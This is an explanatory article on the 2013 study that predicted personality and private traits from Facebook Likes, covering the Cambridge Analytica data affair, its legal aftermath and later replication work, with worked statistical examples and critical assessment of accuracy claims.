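# Predicting personality from Facebook Likes and the Cambridge Analytica affair

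## Facebook Likes, personality tests and the people involved

In 2013 three researchers, two at the University of Cambridge and one at Microsoft, showed that a computer model could estimate people's personality, politics and other private traits from what they had "liked" on Facebook. A year later another Cambridge psychologist, Aleksandr Kogan, set up a company that collected Facebook data through a quiz app. The company supplied personality scores for about 30 million Americans to SCL, the British group behind the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that the app had accessed the data of up to 87 million people worldwide. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for SCL, made the arrangement public in March 2018, and litigation over it continues. Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* that in October 2026 a New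 Mexico judge ordered Facebook's parent company, Meta, to pay $25 billion in a case about its public statements. Meta plans to appeal, according to Katz (2026) in *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case*.

Arguments about the affair tend to conflate three questions: whether Likes can predict personality, whether a message tailored to someone's personality persuades better than an ordinary one, and whether Kogan and his client obtained and used the data wrongly. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a court can find deception even if the personality scores were worthless, and accurate scores would not show that anyone's vote changed.

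People also confuse two apps. David Stillwell owned myPersonality, which he created in 2007, and its volunteers supplied the data for the 2013 study. Kogan ran a separate app, best known as thisisyourdigitallife, which collected the data for SCL. Cambridge Analytica tried to get the 2013 dataset but did not buy it. Witnesses told the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that Stillwell refused the company access, citing data protection concerns, according to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan gave a British parliamentary committee much the same account of the refusal, and he had no obvious reason to favor Stillwell.

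### What a Like is

A Like is a mark of approval that a Facebook user gives with one click. Around 2012, users could like a photo, a friend's status update, or the page of a band, book, restaurant or brand. Facebook recorded who liked what, so a researcher can arrange the data in a large table with a row for each person, a column for each thing anyone has liked, and a 1 in each cell if the person liked that thing or a 0 if not.

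*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) compared Likes with search queries, browsing histories and credit card purchases, which carry similar information. Unlike those records, Likes were "publicly available by default". Strangers could see them unless the user had hidden them, whereas only the bank and anyone it allows can see a card history. Stillwell and Kosinski write in *myPersonality Project website* (2015) that Likes had always been public, and that Facebook made them private by default soon after the 2013 paper appeared. This suggests that the paper prompted the change, a claim to treat with some caution because they are describing the influence of their own work. Kogan's evidence is consistent with some change, since by 2014 his app could collect friends' Likes only where the friends' privacy settings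 allowed it.

Facebook probably chose openness because it sold advertising, which gave it a strong incentive to encourage sharing. Advertising brought in substantially all of its $55.8 billion revenue in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019).

### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five or OCEAN, after their initials. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas and art. Conscientiousness is orderliness and self-discipline. Extraversion is sociability and energy around other people, and agreeableness is warmth and readiness to cooperate. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and feel distress, which some researchers score in reverse as emotional stability. Each person is scored on all five traits, and most people fall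 near the middle of each scale.

In a typical personality test, people rate statements about themselves from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). A test of extraversion might include two statements that describe an extravert, such as "I am the life of the party", and two that describe the opposite, such as "I keep in the background". If someone answers 4 and 5 to the first pair and 2 and 1 to the second, a psychologist reverses the second pair by subtracting each answer from 6, which gives 4 and 5. The four numbers then average 4.5. This score means little until the psychologist compares it with other people's, usually by stating how far it is above or below the average of a large group.

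The personality scores that Kosinski and colleagues predicted came from a questionnaire of only 20 statements, or four per trait if the test spreads them evenly. A test that short measures personality imperfectly, and the same person answering twice will not get the same score. For openness, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.50.

Psychologists can also assess personality traits without questionnaires. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, a review article, describes earlier work that used the words people spoke in life-history interviews, or how tidy and distinctive their offices were. Likes are another indirect measure, and they are attractive because nobody has to take a test.

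### Three numbers for accuracy

The correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line. For example, a model might predict extraversion scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four people who score 2, 1, 4 and 3 on a questionnaire. Both sets average 2.5. Multiplying each person's difference from the average on one measure by their difference on the other gives four products that add up to 3. The squared differences add up to 5 in each set, so r is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6. When the two totals differ, the divisor is the square root of their product.

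Squaring r gives the variance explained, the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for. In the example it is 0.36. Guessing the average of 2.5 for everybody would give squared errors totalling 5. The best straight-line fit based on the model's predictions reduces that total to 3.2, which is 36% less. Squaring is useful because r can sound more impressive than the share of variance it explains. The 2013 study's best result for a personality trait, r = 0.43 for openness, corresponds to about 18% of the variance.

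For traits that put people in one of two groups, researchers often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model rates how likely five people are to be Democrats. The three actual Democrats get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two Republicans get 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a Democrat with a Republican, and the Democrat has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

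Kosinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.85 for predicting political party and described it as telling Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. That wording is easy to misread, because each "case" is a pair made up of one Democrat and one Republican. Classifying people one at a time is harder. When one group is much smaller than the other, most of the people a model assigns to it may not belong there, even if the AUC is high.

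### How apps obtained data before 2015

Outside developers could write a quiz or a game and connect it to Facebook through the Graph API, the interface that sent user data to other companies' programs. The Department of Justice dates the first version of the API to April 2010; the ICO gives 2008. When someone first opened an app, a screen listed the data the app requested and asked for permission. If the user agreed, Facebook sent the data.

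It could also send data about the user's friends, through the friend permission. Those friends saw no permission screen and might never have heard of the app. By default, one user's click made their friends' birthdays, home towns, photos, relationship details, religious and political views and Likes available to developers. According to the Department of Justice, friends could stop this only by finding a setting on the Applications page, which was separate from the Privacy Settings page, and people who used no apps had little reason to look there. Limiting posts to "Friends" did not help, because friends' apps could still collect them. Facebook put a warning about apps on the Privacy Settings page around the time of a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, but removed it about four months after the settlement became final.

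In a lawsuit, the government alleged that developers had to accept rules on what they did with the data, but did so by ticking a box, and that Facebook did not generally vet them first. How friends' data arrived is hardly in dispute, since the ICO and Kogan both describe it in the same way.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Kogan and Alexander Nix, the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, between 250,000 and 270,000 people authorised Kogan's app, and it collected profiles of 50 to 65 million of their friends. That is roughly 200 to 240 friends for each user, which is believable because the median user in the 2013 study's sample had 204. Kogan trained a model on the people for whom he had both survey answers and Likes, then applied it to the friends for whom he had only Likes.

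Facebook announced the end of the friend permission at its developers' conference in April 2014. New apps lost access to friends' data immediately, while existing apps kept it for another year, until April 2015 according to the Department of Justice or May 2015 according to the ICO. Dozens of developers kept access after that under private arrangements, some until June 2018. Anyone who wanted friends' data after the announcement needed an app that was already running, which Kogan had and Cambridge Analytica did not. The ICO found in a July 2018 interim report that Kogan's app gathered most of its information during the extra year.

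### The people and the two apps

| Who | Position | Part in the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Michal Kosinski | Doctoral student at Cambridge in 2013, later a professor at Stanford | Lead author of the 2013 study |
| David Stillwell | Research associate at Cambridge in 2013, later a lecturer there | Co-author; creator and owner of myPersonality |
| Thore Graepel | Researcher at Microsoft | Co-author |
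| Psychometrics Centre | Cambridge centre for psychological testing, founded in 2005 | Academic base of Kosinski and Stillwell |
| Aleksandr Kogan, for a time Aleksandr Spectre | Lecturer in the Cambridge Department of Psychology from 2012 | Built the app that collected SCL's data |
| Global Science Research (GSR) | Company that Kogan co-founded in May 2014 | Carried out the contract with SCL |
| SCL/Cambridge Analytica | British group and its US political brand | Paid for the data collection and used the scores |
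| Alexander Nix | Chief executive of Cambridge Analytica until April 2018 | Signed the 2014 contract for SCL |
| Christopher Wylie | SCL's representative in its talks with the academics | Whistleblower in 2018 |

Despite its name, Cambridge Analytica had no connection with the university, as the University of Cambridge (2018) stated, and GSR was Kogan's private business. Kogan did not belong to the Psychometrics Centre either, according to the University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics*. The ICO's November 2018 report places him there, developing myPersonality with Stillwell, but this is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Stillwell launched the app five years before Kogan came to Cambridge and closed it the year Kogan arrived.

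About six million people took a myPersonality questionnaire, and some 40% of them also chose to donate data from their Facebook profiles. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never recorded data about participants' friends. In *An Update on Our App Investigation*, Archibong (2018) announced that Facebook was banning myPersonality for refusing an audit and for sharing data with too little protection, but said the company had no evidence that the app had accessed friends' information. A University of Cambridge spokesperson told Varsity, the student newspaper, that myPersonality was Stillwell's private venture and kept its data on servers outside the university.

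Kogan's app had three names. By his account, it began as the CPW Lab App, named after his Cambridge laboratory, and collected data from 5,000 to 15,000 survey participants and their friends under terms that promised academic use. In the summer of 2014 it became the GSR App, with new terms that allowed GSR to sell the data, and this version collected the data that went to SCL. He renamed it thisisyourdigitallife late in 2014, and only a few hundred people used that version. Regulators and journalists have generally used the last name for all three versions.

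The one real point of contact between the two projects was that Kogan and his students had access to myPersonality data for academic work in 2013 and 2014. Stillwell and Kosinski write that he was told to delete the data in 2014, and that he assured the university that he had done so and had never used it for SCL. The claim that the two datasets stayed separate therefore depends partly on Kogan's word.

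### Timeline, 2007 to 2026

- June 2007: Stillwell launches myPersonality.
- 2009: Kosinski joins the project.
- April 2010: Facebook opens the first Graph API, which includes the friend permission.
- 2012: Stillwell and Kosinski close myPersonality; Kogan joins the University of Cambridge.
- 11 March 2013: *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* appears online.
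- November 2013: Kogan's app goes live, by the date that CIPPIC (2026), a Canadian law clinic, gives.
- December 2013: SCL's American company, Cambridge Analytica LLC, comes into being in Delaware.
- February 2014: A Cambridge doctoral student introduces Kogan to SCL.
- April 2014: Facebook announces the end of the friend permission.
- 29 May 2014: Kogan incorporates GSR.
- 4 June 2014: GSR and SCL Elections sign their first contract.
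- April to May 2015: The grace period for existing apps ends.
- December 2015: Newspapers report the data collection; Facebook demands deletion.
- May 2017: The ICO opens its inquiry, according to Maastricht University's *ICO's report updates investigation into the use of data analytics*.
- 17 March 2018: The Guardian and The New York Times publish Wylie's account.
- 23 March 2018: ICO officers search Cambridge Analytica's premises.
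- May 2018: Cambridge Analytica files for bankruptcy.
- August 2018: Facebook bans myPersonality.
- November 2018: The ICO reports to Parliament, having fined Facebook £500,000.
- July 2019: US regulators penalise Facebook $5.1 billion in all, by the figures in Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*.
- December 2019: The FTC issues its complaint against Kogan and Nix.
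- October 2020: The ICO (2020) writes to Parliament about the results of its investigation.
- 19 March 2026: The Supreme Court of Canada hears Facebook's appeal against the Privacy Commissioner and reserves judgment.
- 26 August 2026: Meta settles the claims of 46 US states and two territories for $459.3 million, as Kint reported.
- 25 September 2026: A New Mexico jury finds that Facebook misled the public, as reported by Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*.
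- 21 October 2026: The New Mexico court publishes its $25 billion penalty.

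## How the 2013 study predicted traits from Likes

The volunteers in the 2013 study had shared their Likes through myPersonality, along with test scores, survey answers or profile details. Kosinski and colleagues used some volunteers' data to fit a statistical model that predicted this information from Likes, then tested it on other volunteers. The model distinguished some groups well, such as men from women, but it was much weaker on personality. Even the best personality result left more than 80% of the differences between people unexplained.

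### From nine million Likes to a table

The volunteers had liked more than nine million different things, but most of these had only one or a few fans in the sample. A model can't use a page with one fan to predict anything about other people. The researchers therefore dropped every Like shared by fewer than 20 users and every user with fewer than two Likes. That left 58,466 people, all in the United States, and 55,814 Likes.

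The resulting table of ones and zeros had about 3.3 billion cells, but only about 10 million of them, less than 1%, held a 1. People had an average of 170 Likes but a median of 68, because a minority of heavy users pulled the average up.

The researchers compressed the table of Likes before using it to predict traits, because for some traits they had data on fewer than 1,000 people. Giving each of the 55,814 Likes its own weight, and adding up the weights of whatever a person had liked, would have meant estimating far more weights than there were people. In that situation, ordinary regression can fit the sample perfectly by matching chance patterns in it, and then fail on anyone new.

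### What a component is

The researchers used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard mathematical method that replaces many columns with a few "components". A component is a set of weights, one for each Like, and Likes that tend to occur together get large weights in the same component. A small table shows how this works. The people in it are invented, but the researchers did link the first three Likes with high openness and the last two with low openness.

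| | Plato | Leonard Cohen | Sylvia Plath | NASCAR | ESPN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A person's score on a component is the sum of the weights of the things they like. SVD sets the weights to maximize the sum of everyone's squared scores, with the squared weights required to add up to 1. Here the first component has weights of 0.657 each for Plato and Leonard Cohen, 0.369 for Sylvia Plath and 0 for the other two. Ana scores 1.68, Ben scores 1.31, and Cara and Dan score 0. The second component, which must be at right angles to the first, has weights of 0.707 each for NASCAR and ESPN2. Cara and Dan each score 1.41 on it, while Ana and Ben score 0.

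Two numbers now describe each person instead of five. Together they preserve 95% of the table, measured by squared values, but they lose the difference between Ana and Ben. Multiplying Ben's score by the weight for Sylvia Plath gives 1.31 × 0.369, or about 0.48, so the compressed table gives him about half a Like for Plath because his other tastes match Ana's. A lecture example in *Mining Massive Datasets* (Leskovec and Althoff, 2021) uses a table in which every row is a multiple of one of two patterns, so the compression loses nothing.

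Real Likes are far messier, and the first 100 components, which Kosinski and colleagues kept, accounted for only 28% of the variance in their table. They used 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation, where they had data on fewer people. SVD uses only data on who liked what, not on personality, but some of the patterns it found closely tracked a trait. Adding the third component raised the correlation for openness from 0.1 to 0.4, almost its final value, and adding the fifth had a similar effect for extraversion.

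They chose 100 components because accuracy for those two traits had levelled off by that point. Clark and Provost (2016), in *Matrix-Factorization-Based Dimensionality Reduction in the Predictive Modeling Process*, warn that choosing the number of components after seeing test results can make a model look better than it is. The effect here was probably small, since any nearby number would have given about the same accuracy.

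### From components to a prediction

For traits measured on a scale, the researchers used linear regression. It finds a starting value and a multiplier for each component, so that the total comes as close as possible to people's actual scores:

openness = a + b₁ × (component 1) + b₂ × (component 2) + … + b₁₀₀ × (component 100)

Suppose the regression in the small example gave a starting value of 3.5 and multipliers of 0.5 for the first component and -0.5 for the second. A newcomer who likes Sylvia Plath and NASCAR scores 0.369 on the first and 0.707 on the second, so her predicted openness is 3.5 + 0.18 - 0.35, or about 3.3. For traits with two possible values, such as Democrat or Republican, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

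The researchers tested the predictions by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the volunteers at random into ten equal groups, fitted the regression on nine, and used it to predict the traits of the tenth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. For personality, with 54,373 people, each round fitted the regression on about 49,000 and tested it on about 5,400. A regression that fitted only the peculiarities of its sample would do badly on this test. But all the volunteers came from the same quiz app, so the test cannot show how well the model would work on people who would never take the quiz.

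Clark and Provost reran the analysis on a later and larger version of the myPersonality data, with 211,018 users. Most of their results for yes-or-no traits were close to the originals. The AUC was 0.86 for political party, against 0.85 in 2013, and 0.86 for telling gay men from straight men, against 0.88. It rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for drug use and fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for race, though they had to take race from a survey question because they did not have the profile photos. They also found that the compression step was unnecessary for yes-or-no traits if the regression was carefully tuned, but that it improved predictions for nine of the ten traits they tested that were measured on a scale. This is some evidence that the main results do not depend on one technical choice, but it does not independently confirm them, because the data came from the same app.

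The predictions required only ordinary, publicly known mathematics. Kosinski later co-wrote a tutorial on analysing large data sets of this kind, *Mining Big Data to Extract Patterns and Predict Real-Life Outcomes* (2016). The data were scarcer, since the method needed both Likes and personality scores for the same large group of people.

### What the Likes predicted

The table gives the main results, the number of people each is based on, and where the researchers got the trait data that the model was built to predict.

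| Trait | Source of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | Profile photos of 7,000 users | AUC 0.95 |
| Gender | Profiles of 57,505 users | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | Profiles; 4.3% gay | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Profiles of 9,752 users | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Profiles of 18,833 users | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or straight, women | Profiles; 2.4% lesbian | AUC 0.75 |
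| Smoker or non-smoker | Survey of 1,211 users | AUC 0.73 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | Survey of 766 users | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | Profiles of 52,700 users | r = 0.75 |
| Openness | Questionnaire, 54,373 users | r = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | Questionnaire, 54,373 users | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | Short puzzle test, 1,350 users | r = 0.39 |
| Life satisfaction | Questionnaire, 2,340 users | r = 0.17 |

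Among the traits measured on a scale, Likes predicted age best, explaining 56% of the variance. They explained 16% for extraversion and only 3% for life satisfaction. For conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, the correlation was no higher than 0.30, or 9% of the variance. The study suggests that life satisfaction was hard to predict because the questionnaire partly picks up passing moods, whereas people collect Likes over years. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

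Parental separation is the most surprising entry, though its AUC of 0.60 is weak. People whose parents had split up were more likely to like statements about relationships, such as "I'm Sorry I Love You". The University of Cambridge reported in its press release that the researchers considered even this level of accuracy worthwhile for advertisers. An advertiser who reaches a million people can profit from a model even if it is wrong about many of them.

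### How many Likes it takes

Half the users had 68 Likes or fewer, so it matters how quickly accuracy improves with more Likes. The researchers took 500 people who each had at least 300 Likes and predicted their gender, age and openness from random selections of 1 to 300 of those Likes. Predictions from even one random Like were better than guessing. Accuracy rose steeply at first and then more slowly, because each added Like increasingly repeated information from the others. For example, if someone already likes Plato and Leonard Cohen, a Like for Sylvia Plath adds little information.

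All 500 people were heavy users, with more than four times the median number of Likes. The curve shows how accurately a model predicts traits from part of a heavy user's Likes. Someone with only 20 Likes in total may be a different sort of person, and may choose those 20 more or less carefully.

### Curly fries and other odd predictors

The study's best-known finding is that liking "Curly Fries" was among the strongest signs of high intelligence. Others were "Mozart", "Science", "Thunderstorms" and the satirical television program *The Colbert Report*. Signs of low intelligence included "Harley Davidson" and "I Love Being A Mom". Some of these fit stereotypes, but curly fries have no obvious connection to intelligence.

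In her talk *The curly fry conundrum* (2014), the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck offered a possible explanation for why a page's content can be such a poor guide to what a Like reveals, based on homophily, the tendency of people to be friends with others like themselves. If intelligent people tend to have intelligent friends, a page that becomes popular among them can spread from friend to friend and gain an unusually intelligent following, whatever its subject. The 2013 study did not trace how any page spread, however.

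Chance may also have played a part. Only 1,350 people took the intelligence test, and anyone who searches a long list of Likes for the most extreme averages will find some flukes. This is a reason to doubt the curly fries story in particular. It is less of a problem for the model, which used broad patterns across thousands of Likes and was tested on people outside the fitted sample.

The odd predictors matter for privacy because most people reveal very little directly. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an openly gay page such as "Gay Marriage". The model relied mostly on popular pages that were each only slightly informative, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". A man who wanted to hide his sexuality could avoid openly gay pages, but he would have no way of knowing which popular pages to avoid.

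### What the numbers mean for one person

The volunteers' ages had a standard deviation of 10 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would typically be off by roughly that much. Ages predicted from Likes had a correlation of 0.75 with actual ages, which reduces the typical error to 10 × √(1 - 0.75²), or about 6.6 years. That is still often too imprecise to tell a student from someone in their late twenties.

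For personality, a natural test is whether the model puts a person on the correct side of the middle. If predicted and measured scores both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the chance of this is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note by Karl Wuensch, credits the formula to a 1994 paper by Dunlap. It comes from geometry. Imagine a round cloud of points, equally dense in every direction. Two measures with correlation r correspond to two directions across the cloud, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. Each measure cuts the cloud in half with a line through the centre, and the two measures disagree only about points in the two wedges between the lines. When r is 0.43 the angle is 64.5 degrees. The wedges then take up 64.5/180 of the cloud, or 36%, and the measures agree about the other 64%.

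For openness, the study's best personality result, the model would place about 64 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, compared with 50 for a coin toss. For extraversion, the figure is 63. Wuensch gives an example with the same correlation as extraversion, 0.40, in which a man whose father is taller than average has a 63% chance of being taller than average too. A correlation of this size is a weak guide to any one man's height.

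The model is more accurate for people with extreme predictions. Someone whose predicted openness is two standard deviations above the average prediction has about an 83% chance of actually being above the median in openness. Only about one person in 44 has a prediction that high, so a campaign that targeted only such people would leave out almost everyone.

An AUC describes pairs of people, so the results for groups also need converting to show how many individuals the model classifies correctly. Suppose that the model's scores for each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Quantargo's *Convert Standardized Mean Difference to Common Language Effect Sizes* then gives the formula AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. An AUC of 0.85 gives a d of 1.47. With equal numbers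 of Democrats and Republicans, the best cut-off is halfway between the two averages and classifies Φ(1.47/2), or about 77%, of people correctly.

When one group is rare, the gap between the headline and the individual result becomes much larger. The university's press release called the model "88% accurate for determining male sexuality". But only 4.3% of the men in this part of the study had the label "gay", so a rule that called every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time and would find nobody. A more useful calculation takes 10,000 men and chooses a cut-off that catches 80% of the gay ones:

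1. An AUC of 0.88 gives d = √2 × 1.175 = 1.66. Set the average score of straight men at 0 and that of gay men at 1.66.
2. To catch 80% of the gay men, the cut-off must lie 0.84 below their average, at 0.82.
3. About 20.6% of straight men also score above 0.82.
4. Of the 10,000 men, 430 are gay and 9,570 are straight. The model flags 344 of the gay men and about 1,970 of the straight ones.
5. It is therefore right about 344 of the roughly 2,315 men it flags, or 15%.

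A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer straight men but misses more gay men. If it caught only 20% of the gay men, nearly 60% of the men it flagged would be gay, although this result depends heavily on the assumption of normal distributions, which often fails at the extremes. A list that is 15% gay is useful to an advertiser because the proportion is more than three times that of a random list. If a government that punishes homosexuality used the same list, it would put about 1,970 straight men under suspicion along with 344 gay men.

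### Are Likes as good as a personality test?

The study's boldest claim about personality was that, for openness, Likes are "roughly as informative" as the test score itself. Predictions from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43, while scores from two sittings of the questionnaire correlated at 0.50. A person's Likes therefore predict their openness score almost as well as their score from another sitting does.

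This comparison is arithmetically correct, but Likes look good in it mostly because the questionnaire measured openness so unreliably. The model predicted extraversion almost as well as openness, with a correlation of 0.40. Yet according to the paper, predictions for traits other than openness reached only about half the questionnaire's reliability. That implies a reliability of around 0.8 for extraversion, much higher than for openness.

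Random errors in a questionnaire also lower its correlation with any prediction, even a good one. If the errors are purely random, the questionnaire correlates with a person's true openness at √0.50, or 0.71, and the prediction from Likes does so at 0.43/0.71, or 0.61. In that case, Likes come fairly close to the questionnaire's accuracy. But the questionnaire had only 20 items to cover five traits. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, a version five times as long with questions of similar quality would have a reliability of 5 × 0.50/(1 + 4 × 0.50), or 0.83. The study did not show that Likes could replace a more thorough test of this kind.

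### Who the volunteers were and where the labels came from

The volunteers' average age was 25.6, and 62% were women. All had chosen to take a personality quiz on Facebook and share the results. A model fitted to such people may work less well on older voters who use Facebook mainly to look at family photos, and political campaigns have good reason to care about those voters.

The labels are another problem, because the researchers took party, religion and sexual orientation from users' profiles, and many people leave those fields blank. Only about one user in six had a usable political label. The researchers counted someone as a Democrat or Republican only if the profile gave one of a few phrases, such as "Democratic Party" or "GOP", so they excluded anyone who wrote "moderate" or "it's complicated". The paper is not entirely consistent on this, as its main text describes the same 9,752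 people as liberals and conservatives. The researchers labeled a man gay if his profile said he was interested only in men.

People who announce their politics are probably more partisan than those who don't, and more likely to like "Barack Obama" or "Rush Limbaugh". Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to overestimate the model's accuracy for these groups. They reply that the model also predicted things people had reported privately, such as test scores and drug use. Those results show that the model could predict more than what people declared publicly, but not how well it would predict the politics of people who keep them private.

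Most of this criticism does not apply to race and gender. Almost every user had a recorded gender. The researchers judged race from profile photos, and a sample of their judgments agreed almost perfectly with people's own survey answers (r = 0.98). The study's two highest scores, for race and gender, are therefore among the least exposed to bias from self-disclosure. The evidence is less secure for politics and sexuality, where the privacy worry is greatest.

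### The uses and dangers the authors named

The paper ends with a list of uses and a warning. Online shops and even cars could adapt to a user's inferred profile. Psychologists could measure traits over time from behavior, which people might find harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. Marketing could also take account of personality. The paper suggests, for example, that an insurance advertisement might stress security for neurotic users and potential threats for emotionally stable ones. It thus proposed psychological targeting as a benefit a year before Kogan set up GSR, but it offered no evidence that such an advertisement would sell more insurance.

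The paper warned that companies, governments and even a person's Facebook friends could apply the software to large numbers of people "without obtaining their individual consent and without them noticing". It noted that a US retailer had used shopping records to work out which customers were pregnant and send them offers, and that a flood of vouchers for maternity clothes could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to her family. It also warned that a prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life even if it was wrong. The calculation for gay men shows how many predictions could be wrong.

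The researchers proposed giving users transparency and control over their information. In the press release, Stillwell said he would go on using Facebook but might be more careful with its privacy settings, and Graepel advised people never to share content with "unfamiliar parties". This advice was sensible but incomplete, because the friend permission let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it. The paper's warning was clear and, given what happened next, justified. People later disputed whether it was enough in a paper that also explained how to make the predictions.

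### Comparing the computer with friends and spouses

Two of the researchers, Kosinski and Stillwell, then compared the computer's judgments with those of people who knew the person. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire, five times as long as the one in the 2013 study. A model predicted their scores from Likes. Facebook friends of some of the volunteers also rated them, on a questionnaire of only ten items. The researchers measured how closely each set of judgments matched the volunteers' own answers.

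Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was 0.56 for the computer and 0.49 for the friends, a smaller difference than the title might suggest. By the formula for the median, the computer would put about 69 people in 100 on the correct side of the median and a friend about 66. The computer's correlation is well above those for personality in the 2013 study, probably partly because the longer questionnaire measured personality more reliably. A later meta-analysis, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, put the average correlation for predictions from Facebook data at 0.34.

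The finding that reached the public was how many Likes the computer needed to judge someone's personality more accurately than people who knew them. According to a University of Cambridge press release, it needed 10 to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the computer to do better than a parent or sibling but not quite as well as a spouse. The researchers took the accuracy of each kind of human judge from an earlier meta-analysis and worked out how many Likes the model needed to match it, rather than comparing the computer with each volunteer's own spouse. The judges in the meta-analysis had rated other people, often with other questionnaires, so the exact numbers of Likes deserve less confidence than the order of the relationships.

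"More accurate" also meant only closer to what people said about themselves. If a man thinks he is easy-going and his wife knows that he is not, her judgment counts as wrong. The computer had a further advantage because the researchers had fitted it to thousands of people's answers to the same questionnaire it was predicting, while the friends had no training in how people tend to answer it.

Youyou and colleagues addressed part of this problem by testing how well the scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's personality scores predicted these outcomes better than the friends' ratings did, and predicted some of them better than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores did. This is stronger evidence that the computer's scores measured something real, though not necessarily personality. A model trained to predict openness from Likes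 will give weight to pages popular with liberals, because liberals tend to score higher on openness. Its openness score therefore also reflects political views, and could predict someone's politics better than a questionnaire does without measuring their openness any better.

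## Whether later studies confirmed the predictions

Later studies mostly found personality about as predictable as Kosinski and colleagues had, with average correlations between 0.3 and 0.4. However, most reused the myPersonality data. They are good evidence that the result does not depend on one method, but weaker evidence that it holds for people who never took the quiz.

### The pooled estimates

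*Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. It found average correlations between digital footprints and personality traits from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, or 8% to 16% of the variance in each trait. Some of the studies it pooled had only correlated a trait with a single measure of online activity. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) therefore included only studies in which a model predicted Facebook users' traits.

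The remaining 23 studies had an average correlation of 0.34, which corresponds to about 12% of the variance. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Marengo and Montag counted only the best model from each study. Models that included demographic details such as age and gender were more accurate, so some of the accuracy may come from those details and not from what people did on Facebook.

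Seventeen of the 23 studies used myPersonality data. Only four used entirely their own data, from samples of 62 to 565 people. Their correlations ranged from -0.16 to 0.77, which is too wide a range to confirm or refute the predictions.

*Digital data and personality* (2024) gives the newest pooled estimate, which is slightly lower, at 0.30 across 42 studies of many kinds of digital data. The same review pooled studies in which people judged personality, and those judgments correlated with self-ratings more strongly, from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. Youyou and colleagues found that computers judged personality better than people did. The review does not refute that result, which came from comparing both kinds of judgment on the same volunteers, but it suggests that the result does not hold for computer predictions in general.

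In *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, Marengo and Settanni (2024) used separate data, sorting up to ten years of Likes from 601 Italian adults into 20 topics. As expected, more open people liked more arts pages, and extraverts liked more nightclubs and restaurants. But the strongest average correlation with any topic was 0.15 in size, and none reached 0.10 for agreeableness or emotional stability. The study supports the direction of the earlier findings but doesn't confirm their size, because a model that combined the topics would do better.

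### A dissenting reanalysis

Omelianenko reached a more negative conclusion in *Applying Deep Machine Learning for psycho-demographic profiling of Internet users* (2017). He used data that Kosinski had published for a tutorial, keeping 19,742 American users with at least 50 Likes each. He tried regression as well as neural networks, which can capture nonlinear relationships. He reported "poor prediction accuracy" for almost all the personality traits, but a strong link between Likes and age, gender and political views.

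His correlations for personality were close to those other researchers found. The table compares them with the pooled averages and the results of *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (Cutler and Kulis, 2018), which used the words in people's posts instead of their Likes.

| Trait | Pooled average, Marengo and Montag | Likes, regression, Omelianenko | Likes, neural network, Omelianenko | Posts, Cutler and Kulis |
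|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
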